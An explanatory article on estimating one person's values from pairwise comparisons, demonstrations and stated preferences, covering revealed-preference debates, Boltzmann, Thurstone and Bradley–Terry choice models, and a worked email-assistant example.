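# Pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and stated preferences as evidence of one person's values

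## Three kinds of evidence about what a person wants

Pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and stated preferences are three kinds of evidence that a researcher or an AI system can use to estimate what one person wants. In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two options that someone else has chosen. In a demonstration, the person gives an example of the desired behaviour, such as a text they wrote or a route they drove. A stated preference is the person's own description of what they want, in words or as importance ratings. To infer values from this evidence alone, an analyst must assume a rule for how values lead to choices, behaviour and words, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that rule.

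The methods developed in separate fields. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to place things, such as handwriting specimens, on a numerical scale using one observer's repeated and inconsistent judgements between pairs of them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even modern analysis of demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and set out to rebuild the theory on consumers' observed choices. In computer science, Ng and Russell addressed how to infer a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues replaced the reward that a learning system normally receives from its environment with a human overseer's preferences between segments of behaviour.

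### Where people give this evidence

An optician who flips between two lenses and asks which is clearer is collecting pairwise comparisons. The patient can answer without knowing anything about optics. AI companies ask their users the same sort of question. In Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, users occasionally see two responses to their prompt side by side and choose the one they prefer. Google's *Feedback* policy calls this Inline Preference Voting. OpenAI has also asked ChatGPT users to choose between responses, and a user's complaint on its forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the on-screen question as "Which response do you prefer?"

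Companies mostly want pairwise votes to improve a model for everybody. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers train a single scoring model on the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. One user's votes have the same form, but an assistant serving that user has far fewer of them to work with.

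People often give demonstrations without being asked. A commuter who takes the river road every morning, when the motorway would also do, shows a regular passenger something about what they like in a drive. For AI, the obvious example is a user's earlier emails. Gmail's "Help me write" can now match the tone and style of these emails in its drafts, according to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), and Google's account of the feature in Fortune (2026) also mentions typical greetings and sign-offs. A user who rewrites the assistant's draft before sending it also gives a demonstration, though the assistant supplied the starting point.

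A stated preference is a person's own description of what they want, such as a customer asking a barber for "short at the sides, and leave the top". OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can write custom instructions with information about themselves and how they would like the system to respond. These apply to all chats, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limits as 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a cruder option, a menu in which the user sets "Warmth" to More, Default or Less.

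### "Stated" and "revealed"

The words "stated preference" and "revealed preference" cause trouble, because economists and AI researchers draw the line between them in different places.

Economists usually use "revealed preference" to mean choices that people made in real life, such as which train they took or which car they bought. "Stated preference" includes choices made in a survey, such as which of two phones the respondent would buy. These choices count as stated because they are hypothetical, even though the respondent doesn't describe a preference. Hypothetical choices are useful because they can include products missing from the sales data. If every fast car on a dealer's lot is also German and expensive, sales records can't separate the appeal of speed from the appeal of the brand, but a survey designer can ask people whether they would buy a fast, cheap car.

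AI researchers tend to call a preference stated when a person describes it and revealed when it is inferred from anything else the person does. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, uses a dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Chen calls the importance reports stated preferences and the ratings revealed preferences, although a person who rates a response buys nothing and need not choose between two things. Ellis and Huang (2026) are economists, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* uses the labels the same way. Their participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries (the revealed preferences) and wrote a prompt for an AI agent (the stated preference). Agents working from either the choices or the prompt could later determine a participant's bonus,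 so the older test of whether the stakes were real would not have distinguished the two.

From here on, "stated preference" means a person's own description of what they want, not a choice between options. A hypothetical choice between two phones counts as a pairwise comparison. "Revealed preference" means a preference inferred from a person's choices, whether in a survey or in a shop.

### Reward functions

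Most of this work tries to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each option or course of behaviour a number for how good it is by the person's own standards. Economists call this a utility function. The word "reward" came into computing from the psychology of animal learning, as Lambert and colleagues recount, and in reinforcement learning a program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer can write down the reward for a game of backgammon, but nobody can write one down for "an email I would be happy to send", so researchers try to infer it from evidence.

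Putting numbers on preferences settles trade-offs. Suppose an assistant knows that its user likes warm emails and short emails. The assistant still can't tell whether the user would prefer a long, warm draft or a short, plain one. A reward function specifies how much extra length the user would accept for more warmth, so the assistant can use it to compare drafts the user has never seen.

Lambert and colleagues list several assumptions behind representing a person's preferences as a reward function, including that preferences exist and can be quantified. They cite a minority of economists who think measuring preferences is close to hopeless, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. They add that a reward function in reinforcement learning is supposed to return the same value every time in the same situation, while human preferences change over time.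 A reward function can still be useful despite these objections, but they are a reason to treat it as a model of a person for a particular purpose and period. Even a function that fits someone's choices may not show what is good for them.

### An email assistant with four drafts

A small invented case makes the rest easier to follow. One person uses an email assistant and cares about two features of a draft. Warmth is either 0 (plain) or 1 (warm), and the user values it at +1.0. Length counts against a draft, at −0.5 for each hundred words. The reward of a draft is therefore

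r = 1.0 × warmth − 0.5 × (words ÷ 100)

and the assistant can write four drafts.

| Draft | Warmth | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, short | 0 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Plain, long | 0 | 200 | −1.0 |
| Warm, short | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Warm, long | 1 | 200 | 0 |

For this user, warmth makes up for two hundred extra words, so they prefer the long warm draft to the short plain one by half a point. The assistant sees none of these numbers and has to infer the two weights, +1.0 and −0.5, from what the user does and says.

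### Choices from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot can interpret picking a draft, writing an email and typing an instruction in the same way, as a choice the person makes, often without noticing, from a set of options. In one of their examples, a person switches off a robot that they could have left running. The person has chosen for the robot to stop where it is rather than carry on with what it was about to do, which is evidence that stopping has the higher reward.

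To apply the idea an analyst needs to specify two things. One is the choice set, the options the person was in fact choosing among, whether or not anyone listed them. The other is a grounding, a function that maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. Rewards attach to behaviour, and a sentence such as "avoid the rug" has no reward of its own until somebody works out which paths across the room it allows. With both in hand, Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

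P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here C is the choice set, c is the option the person chose, ψ is the grounding, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several possible behaviours, its reward is the average of their rewards.

The consistency parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the email user would pick each of the four drafts a quarter of the time. At β = 1, the value used for this user throughout, the user picks the short warm draft 46 per cent of the time, and at β = 5, 92 per cent. Economists and psychologists derive the same formula in other ways, including from random influences on utility. Jeon and colleagues add a derivation for a person who settles for "good enough". If we know only the average amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best, the Boltzmann model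 is the distribution that assumes least beyond that, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

In a comparison, the choice set has two options, and each represents only itself. A user offered the long warm draft (reward 0) and the short plain one (reward −0.5) picks the warm one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 per cent. The user picks the lower-reward draft the other 38 per cent of the time, so an assistant that has only a single click to go on may infer the wrong preference.

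When the user writes an email unaided, the set contains everything they might have written. If the four drafts stand in for that set, the user writes the short warm email 46 per cent of the time, the long warm one 28 per cent, the short plain one 17 per cent and the long plain one 10 per cent (the figures are rounded).

When a person states a preference, the options are the things they could have said, and what the statement is evidence for depends on those alternatives. Suppose the user will tell the assistant either "be warm" or "keep it short". Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction as standing for all the behaviours consistent with it, each equally likely. "Be warm" therefore stands for the two warm drafts, with an average reward of 0.25, and "keep it short" stands for the two short ones, with an average of 0. The user says "be warm" 56 per cent of the time. If they could also have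 said "be warm and keep it short", which has a reward of 0.5, they say "be warm" alone only 33 per cent of the time.

### What each act rules out

The differences in information are clearest when the user never errs, which is the limit as β becomes very large. Each choice then gives a set of inequalities that the true reward function must satisfy. If w is the weight on warmth and l is the weight on a hundred words, someone who picks the long warm draft over the short plain one shows that w + 2l ≥ l, so w + l ≥ 0. This rules out half of the plane of possible weights. Someone who writes the short warm email has passed over three other drafts, which shows that w ≥ 0 and l ≤ 0 and leaves a quarter of the plane.

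Jeon and colleagues also find, in a toy world where a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, that fewer reward functions fit a demonstration than fit a comparison. Their comparison gives no information about how much the person cares about reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

If the user says "be warm" when the only alternative was "keep it short", this implies that w + l is at least zero, just as the comparison did. But if the user can make mistakes, the instruction is weaker evidence than the comparison, because averaging over the drafts that fit each instruction halves the gap in reward, from 0.5 to 0.25. The probability was therefore 56 per cent for the instruction and 62 per cent for the comparison.

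Because the user is fallible, no single act rules out a reward function for good, so the assistant has to adjust its belief by degrees. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that function gives to what the person did, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to the true weights and to a rival set on which the user dislikes length just as much but is indifferent to warmth. On the rival weights, the long warm draft is the worse of the pair and has a 38 per cent chance of being chosen. After one click on that draft, the assistant's confidence in the true weights rises from 50 to 62 per cent. After five such clicks in a row, it reaches 92 per cent if the clicks are independent.

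This arithmetic assumes that the choice set is known, and in practice the kinds of evidence differ in how well it is known. A company that shows two responses knows what they were, and Google records the options it presented along with the vote. Even then, the person may have another option that the analyst left out. For example, the ChatGPT user who complained on the forum dealt with the question by deleting the chat.

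A demonstration does not come with a list of the options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the person searches over far more possibilities than anyone could show them. They also see a risk, because an analyst who guesses the options wrongly may infer the wrong reward. For example, a user typing on a phone between meetings may never have considered the 200-word email. Edits allow a more cautious reading. If the assistant drafts the long plain email and the user turns it into the short warm one, the analyst can treat the edit as a comparison between those two versions alone. This narrows the possible weights to half the map, whereas the full demonstration narrows them to a quarter, but it does not require guessing what else the user considered.

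An analyst interpreting free-form instructions has to guess both what else the person might have said and which behaviour the words refer to. A settings menu removes much of this guesswork. ChatGPT's Warmth control has three listed positions, and OpenAI describes "Less" as making the tone more neutral without changing the response's length or completeness. If the email assistant had such a control, a user could ask for warmth without saying anything about length, but could not say how many extra words they would accept for it.

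## Deciding what the estimate should measure: choices, judgements or welfare

An analyst who fits a reward function to one person's behaviour may want to estimate what the person will choose, what they judge to be better, or what is good for them. These often coincide. For example, a user who picks a short, warm email will probably pick it again, thinks it is the better email, and is not harmed by sending it.

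Choices, judgements and welfare differ for a user who opens a video app in bed each night, means to watch for twenty minutes and is still scrolling an hour and a half later. In the morning the user says they should have stopped after twenty minutes. Suppose also that watching any video this late makes them sleep less, though they have never noticed the connection. The best prediction for tonight is ninety minutes, the user thinks twenty is right, and the best amount for them may be none. An assistant that aimed to predict the user's choices would load the next video before the user asked for it. An assistant that followed the user's judgement would close the app after twenty minutes, and one that aimed at their welfare might suggest watching before dinner, which the user never requested and may resent.

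More nights of data would make the first of these numbers more precise, but not the others. Economists and philosophers debated this issue under the name "revealed preference" long before video apps existed. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes three positions that share the name. The first is the research programme that Samuelson began, which now supplies methods for constructing a utility function from a finite list of choices. The second holds that economists should use only choices as evidence. The third, and most contested, holds that a preference is just a pattern of choices. If that were right, the scroller would prefer ninety minutes despite regretting it in the morning.

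### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that the notion of revealed preference "is unclear and should be abandoned". He thought its defenders had wrongly turned a fair worry about whether economics is testable into a ban on mentioning subjective states. The ban fails because people choose according to what they believe about their options. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream, so inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

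Suppose the user of an email assistant picks a draft that is a hundred words longer because it explains the background to a project. Let d be what the explanation is worth to the user if the recipient needs it, and p the probability the user gives to the recipient needing it. Length counts −0.5 per hundred words, so a user who makes no mistakes picks the longer draft when p × d is at least 0.5. A user who is nearly sure that the recipient is new to the project (p = 0.9) will pick it if d = 0.6, and so will a user who thinks this unlikely (p = 0.1) if d = 6. However often the choice is repeated, the assistant learns only about the product of p and d.

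This matters even to an analyst who only wants to predict the users' choices. If both users think a new recipient has an even chance of needing the background, the explanation is now worth 0.3 to the first user, who picks the short draft, and 3 to the second, who picks the long one.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose inferring beliefs from bets. In their example, a person chooses between a bet that gives a 45 per cent chance of a dollar if a coin lands tails and one that gives a 55 per cent chance if it lands heads. Someone who bets on tails must think tails is more likely, as long as they want the dollar and don't care how the coin lands for its own sake. If they bet this way after six heads in a row, and the other way round after six tails, they believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that the other side is "due".

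Once the analyst knows about the mistake, they can infer preferences from other choices. Suppose that after six heads the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. They wrongly expect tails and chose blueberries for that outcome, so they like blueberries more. An analyst who explained the bets as a taste for betting on change could conclude nothing about which berries the person prefers. An email assistant can often learn the user's belief more easily, by asking them whether the recipient knows the project.

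### Manners, commitment and the menu

A person can also know exactly what the options are and choose one for reasons other than their own benefit. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised the assumption that people always act in their own interest. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe his argument as based on three kinds of motive: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone who helps from sympathy feels bad about another person's trouble, so helping makes them feel better too, whereas someone acting from commitment helps because they think they should, even if they expect to be worse off.

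An email user might spend an evening writing a long reply to a former student when they would much rather be reading. The reply is decent evidence of how they will answer the next student and of what they think is right, but poor evidence that they enjoy writing long replies. Sen thought a single ranking of options was not enough to represent such a person and wanted to add metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. A metaranking could also represent someone who wants to watch one more video but would prefer to want sleep.

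Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that no one can tell whether choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone. A dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket (y) or nothing (x) takes nothing. When the basket also holds a second apple (z), the same guest takes y. The guest has chosen x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}.

Leaving ties aside, no reward function over these three options fits both choices, because the first requires r(x) > r(y) and the second requires r(y) > r(x). The Boltzmann model allows for error but still can't accommodate a guest who regularly chooses this way. In that model the odds of y against x are exp(β(r(y) − r(x))), which don't depend on z. Adding a second apple, z, therefore can't change whether the guest usually prefers the first apple, y, to nothing, x. Yet the guest's behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows about table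 manners. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside choice, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

The usual repair is to describe the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "one apple of two" count as different things. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". This works, but an analyst can add too much detail. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if the description included every feature of the situation, each option would be available in exactly one decision, and past choices would give almost no guidance about new ones. So the analyst needs a short list of features that matter to this person.

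Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that revealed preference theorists can accept all of this and keep their view by adopting a "limited mentalism", which includes the person's beliefs in the description of the options but still treats preference itself as a matter of behaviour. Beck reports two conditions from Thoma's work. The description should fit what the person believes about the options, and it should include a perceived feature whenever the person would choose differently if they believed the feature was absent. Beck objects to the second condition because the obvious explanation of why a feature changes someone's choices is that they care about it, so an analyst who looks for such features is collecting facts about preferences as well as beliefs.

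I think Beck makes the better argument in that exchange, but a point on which the two agree is more useful for estimating one person's reward.

Both expect the analyst to learn what the person believes about the options and which features change their mind. An assistant with that knowledge will make better predictions, but it will not learn from it whether the polite guest would have enjoyed the apple, which is what a host planning a treat wants to know.

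Beck also warns about prediction itself. Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. An analyst who has watched only ordinary days can fit a utility function that ranks coffee above tea. It will match every observation but wrongly predict coffee before an important meeting.

### Mistakes

Unlike the guest, the scroller disowns the choice afterwards. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Late-night video meets at least two of these, since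 autoplay makes continuing passive and the tiredness comes the next day, whereas a choice between two short emails meets hardly any.

Beshears and colleagues also list six ways of identifying normative preferences, some of which suit a single person better than others. An assistant can remove the default, so that the user has to say whether to continue. It can give more weight to what the user chooses after long experience. It can ask the user to report their preferences, or fit a model that includes the suspected bias alongside the preferences. The remaining two methods, averaging many people's choices and looking at what well-informed people choose, use evidence from other people, so they are reliable only to the extent that those people resemble the user.

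An economist may worry that if the theory allows for mistakes, the analyst can explain away any choice they dislike. Köszegi and Rabin reply that the standard theory also rests on assumptions that no behaviour can test. In their deliberately absurd example, a person would be happiest if a painful death were imposed on them, but prefers cake whenever they have a choice. The person always chooses cake, so their choices cannot refute the hypothesis that the imposed death would make them happiest. Economists dismiss this hypothesis because they assume, reasonably, that having a choice does not change how a person ranks the outcomes.

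An assistant that acts without asking relies on the same assumption, which can fail in everyday situations. A user might pick the more polished of two apologies when asked, but be upset to find that the assistant had sent one for them.

### Welfare without looking behind the choice

Bernheim and Rangel try to base welfare on choices alone, without a theory of the person's underlying aims. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the person's choice but that a planner choosing on their behalf would treat as irrelevant. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is labelled the default. They write x P* y, "x is unambiguously chosen over y", if the person never chooses y when x is available. P* cannot contain cycles, and it is the most discerning criterion that never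 overrules a choice.

Suppose the scroller sets a twenty-minute limit at breakfast and dismisses it at night. The scroller has now chosen each option over the other once, so P* does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal. Some people would trust the earlier choice because the person made it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because only then could the person appreciate what was on offer. They write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

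Their framework lets an analyst prune, or exclude, suspect choices, such as those made when someone was confusing or manipulating the person. If the analyst excludes the night-time choices, twenty minutes ranks above ninety. But the reason for excluding them has to come from something other than the choices themselves, perhaps evidence that the user was half asleep or did not see the limit.

The word "never" causes a separate problem when one person's choices are noisy. The email user in the running example prefers the long warm draft to the short plain one and picks it 62 per cent of the time. The chance that they pick it in all of ten independent comparisons is below 1 per cent. Read literally, P* would therefore almost certainly fail to rank the two drafts, which differ by half a point of reward. An analyst could replace "never" with "seldom", but would then need a theory of error, which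 the criterion was meant to avoid.

In a later paper, Bernheim defends the approach by arguing that the alternatives are worse, because inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties. That may be a good reason for a government to adopt P*. Köszegi and Rabin's method, which states an assumption about the person's mistake and estimates the underlying preference, is more useful to an assistant that has to recommend something soon. The assistant can still follow Bernheim and Rangel in recording which choices it discarded and why.

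### Longer sessions, lower utility

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when a platform ignores this problem. Their platform aims to make users happy rather than to make a profit, and it treats longer sessions as a sign of success. This is like a host refilling an empty bowl of crisps for a guest who wanted to stop eating them.

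The user in the model has two parts. System 2 deliberates and looks ahead, while system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. Each item gives system 2 an average value v while system 2 is interested, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Watching an item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

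A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user watches 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 carries on for another p ÷ (1 − p) items, each at a loss of W. Expected utility S and session length T are

S = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

T = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform altogether, and both are zero. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results for four kinds of content:

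| Content | q | p | Items watched | Utility to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Harder still | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen the session from five items to seven. One raises the user's utility by a point and the other removes most of it, but the platform cannot tell from session length which has happened. In the last row the user quits, so a platform that kept making its content harder to put down would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

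Compulsive content is not always bad in this model, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.8p and q stays at 4/5. Utility then peaks at p = 0.5, where the user watches six items and gains 3.5. Engagement peaks at about p = 0.86, where the user watches nearly eleven items but gains nothing.

In the model, the decision to open the app is better evidence than the rest of the user's behaviour because system 2 makes it. A user who keeps coming back therefore expects to gain something overall, though the visits do not reveal how much. Kleinberg and colleagues make a judgement of their own when they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones and call their satisfaction welfare. That seems right for the scroller who regrets the lost evening, but it would be wrong for someone who regrets every hour of rest because they think they should always be working. System 2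 would also miss the unnoticed loss of sleep.

### What a preference leaves out

An analyst may decide to estimate the person's considered judgement, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that a ranking of options can capture it. They argue that a preference is a thin concept because it records that one option is better than another but not why. People reach their preferences by applying thick concepts such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

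The missing reasons matter when the assistant meets a new case. Suppose two users both value warmth in emails at +1.0, so their rewards for the four drafts are identical. One wants to be kind, and the other has noticed that friendly emails get quicker answers. When each writes to a bereaved colleague who need not reply, the first still wants warmth, but the second no longer has a reason to want it.

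Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, trades the results off against each other as far as they can, and then decides. A reward function with weights on warmth and length resembles this, but it assumes that the trade-off always succeeds, when it may sometimes fail. In their example, a person choosing between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom might not prefer either option or regard them as equally good.

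One way to tell such a gap from a tie is to improve one option slightly. If the options were tied, the person should now prefer the improved one, whereas a person facing a gap would still be undecided. This test is almost useless when the data are noisy. Suppose the email user is split evenly between a frank reply and a tactful one, and the assistant cuts ten words from the frank reply. If the two were truly tied, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would predict that the frank reply's share of choices rises from 50 per cent to about 51, a change that would take thousands of repeated choices to detect. The person could instead tell the assistant that they can't decide.

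Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off. For a general assistant, they would target the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) accepts their criticism but disputes that this solves the problem, because the norms of a role can also be incommensurable, as when a good assistant ought to be both candid and discreet. It also expects preference-based methods to remain important because behavioural data are so abundant. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the critique and objects that current methods treat preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as homogeneous and static. Estimating each person separately accounts for differences between people, but not for changes in one person over time.

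These objections don't apply to estimating how many extra words a user will accept for a warmer email, since people make that tradeoff every day, but they are a strong reason not to extend the same method to whether the user should emigrate.

### From each kind of evidence to each target

For an assistant that acts on one person's behalf, the person's considered judgement is usually the best target, because the person can inspect the estimate and correct it. An assistant that only predicts choices may reinforce habits the person dislikes, and one that aims at welfare must sometimes overrule the person. How much the analyst must infer to estimate any of these targets depends on the evidence.

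A pairwise comparison is most directly evidence of a person's judgement, because the person sees both options and is usually asked which they prefer. An analyst who uses it to predict everyday behaviour must assume that the person would choose the same way when they have more options and must live with the result. An analyst who uses it to estimate welfare must assume that the person can foresee how each option would affect them. That assumption is reasonable for two short emails but much less so for two pension plans.

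Demonstrations most directly support predictions about what a person will choose. A commuter who takes the river road every morning will probably take it tomorrow, whatever the reason. Their choice shows that they judge the river road better only if they knew about the motorway, could have taken it and did what they meant to do. A user who scrolls through ninety minutes of video without meaning to doesn't meet the last condition. They would never offer this as an example of how they want to spend the night, but an analyst with only the app's logs might mistake it for one. To draw conclusions about the commuter's welfare, the analyst must also assume that the commuter's judgement is sound and that the commuter isn't taking the river road out of duty, for example to give a neighbour a lift.

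A stated preference is also evidence of a person's judgement, and it can include their reasons. An assistant told to "be honest, but kind" learns something it would otherwise have to guess from clicks. Using the statement to predict choices also requires assuming that people act as they say they want to, and the scroller's "twenty minutes" was sincere but predicted their behaviour badly. Using it as a guide to welfare requires assuming that people understand their own interests, but this user never connected the videos with the lost sleep. To discover that connection, an analyst would need to know how the user slept, and would still have to decide how much a night's sleep matters compared with an evening's entertainment.

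## Modelling pairwise comparisons

The email user prefers the long warm draft to the short plain one but picks it only 62 per cent of the time. To infer a reward from that percentage, an analyst needs to explain why the user picks the short draft the other 38 per cent of the time. The usual explanation is the random utility model, which assumes that a person always picks the option with the highest utility, but that part of the utility varies between occasions in ways the analyst can't see.

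For each draft, write

U = V + ε

V is the visible part, which the analyst computes from recorded features, here w × warmth + l × (words ÷ 100). The random part, ε, stands for everything else, such as a clumsy phrase, who the email is for, or how the user slept. The user picks draft A over draft B when V_A + ε_A is larger than V_B + ε_B, so

P(A over B) = P(ε_B − ε_A < V_A − V_B)

An analyst can therefore turn a percentage into a difference in V only after choosing a distribution for ε.

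### Normal errors

Thurstone used the normal distribution. In his model, an observer's impressions of two handwriting specimens each fluctuate around a typical value. If the two impressions fluctuate independently with the same standard deviation σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((V_A − V_B) ÷ (√2 × σ))

where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. For the email user's 62 per cent, that point is 0.31, which puts the two drafts about 0.44σ apart.

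Thurstone saw that an observer's judgements of two specimens might not be independent. A generous mood raises both judgements, so it cancels out of the comparison. Contrast can push the judgements apart, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse.

According to *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), economists had their own reason to like this model. One person who draws a new utility function on each occasion produces the same choice frequencies as a crowd of people who each have a fixed utility function and choose once. So if 62 per cent of a company's pooled votes favour warm drafts, each user may pick the warm draft 62 per cent of the time, or 62 per cent of users may always pick it and the rest may never pick it. An assistant could soon predict the choices of a user who never wavers, but it could not reliably predict each choice of a user who wavers, however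 much data it had.

### Extreme-value errors and the logit

With more than two options, normal errors give no simple formula for the choice probabilities. A different distribution does. Suppose the errors are independent and each has

P(ε < t) = exp(−e^(−t))

Statisticians now call this the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution, though McFadden calls it Weibull in his survey. It looks like a normal curve with a longer tail on the right.

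To find the probability that the user picks A, first hold ε_A at some value t. Draft B then loses if ε_B is less than V_A − V_B + t, which has probability exp(−e^(−(V_A − V_B + t))). Next, average this over all values of t, using the density of ε_A, which is e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t)). Substituting s = e^(−t) turns the average into an easy integral over s from 0 to infinity:

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−s × (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))) ds = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))

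Each further option k adds a term e^(V_k − V_A) inside the bracket, which gives the general formula

P(A) = e^(V_A) ÷ Σ e^(V_k)

where the sum runs over all the options, A included. This is the logit, and it is the same as the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Dividing every error by β has the same effect on choices as multiplying every V by β, so a larger β means smaller errors.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 without using errors. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options become available, and showed that each option can then be assigned a positive number proportional to its probability of being chosen. Writing each number as e^V gives the logit. McFadden showed that a random utility model with independent and identically distributed errors yields Luce's formula only when the errors have the extreme value distribution.

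With two options, the logit model is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Most AI developers now fit it to pairwise votes.

### Solving for the email user's weights

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal the difference in V. Two pairs of drafts are enough to find both of the email user's weights.

| Pair | Difference in V | Picks the long draft | Log-odds |
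|---|---|---|---|
| Long warm against short plain | w + l | 62% | 0.5 |
| Long warm against short warm | l | 38% | −0.5 |

The pair whose options differ only in length gives l = −0.5. Putting this into w + l = 0.5 gives w = 1.0, so the analyst has recovered the true weights from the percentages alone. Measuring those percentages accurately takes many more clicks than most users would put up with. With more features and more pairs, the calculation becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

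Because the formula uses only differences in reward, any feature that both drafts share cancels out. If every draft ends with "Best wishes", the assistant can't learn from the user's clicks whether the user likes that ending. Adding ten points to the reward of all four drafts also doesn't change the predicted choices, so the assistant can learn which draft is best but not whether any of them is good enough to send.

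### Consistency looks like strength

A second user has the same values but β = 2. This user picks the long warm draft over the short plain one 73 per cent of the time, and over the short warm one 27 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.0 and −1.0, so an analyst who assumes β = 1 gets w = 2.0 and l = −1.0. The second user appears to care twice as much about everything but is only more consistent, because comparisons determine only the product of β and the weights.

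For both users, the trade-off w ÷ −l is still 2, so one step of warmth is worth two hundred extra words. This is enough to rank drafts for either user, but not to decide whose request to handle first or whether a slightly better draft is worth interrupting someone for.

Even the trade-off is reliable only if β is the same for every pair. Suppose the second user judges the warm and plain drafts at a desk, with β = 2, but judges the two warm drafts on a phone between meetings, with β = 1. The log-odds are then 1.0 and −0.5. An analyst who combines them gets w = 1.5 and l = −0.5, and concludes that this user would read three hundred extra words for warmth.

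### When a percentage measures strength of preference

Strength of preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the assistant can open an email with a joke that usually pleases the recipient but occasionally offends, or leave the joke out. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResponseRank*, a slight preference for the good outcome over the mediocre one might favour the safe choice, while a strong preference could justify the risk.

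The Bradley–Terry model measures how strongly someone prefers one option to another by how often they choose it. This works only if the errors in their choices are about the same size for every pair and their distribution has the shape the analyst assumed. Almost anyone offered £10 or £9.99 will take the £10 every time, though they hardly care about the penny. Someone choosing between two job offers may care a great deal and still change their mind daily.

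The shape of the error distribution matters most for lopsided choices. A 99 per cent preference is about 7.6 times as strong as a 62 per cent one if errors are normal, and 9.4 times as strong if they follow an extreme-value distribution.

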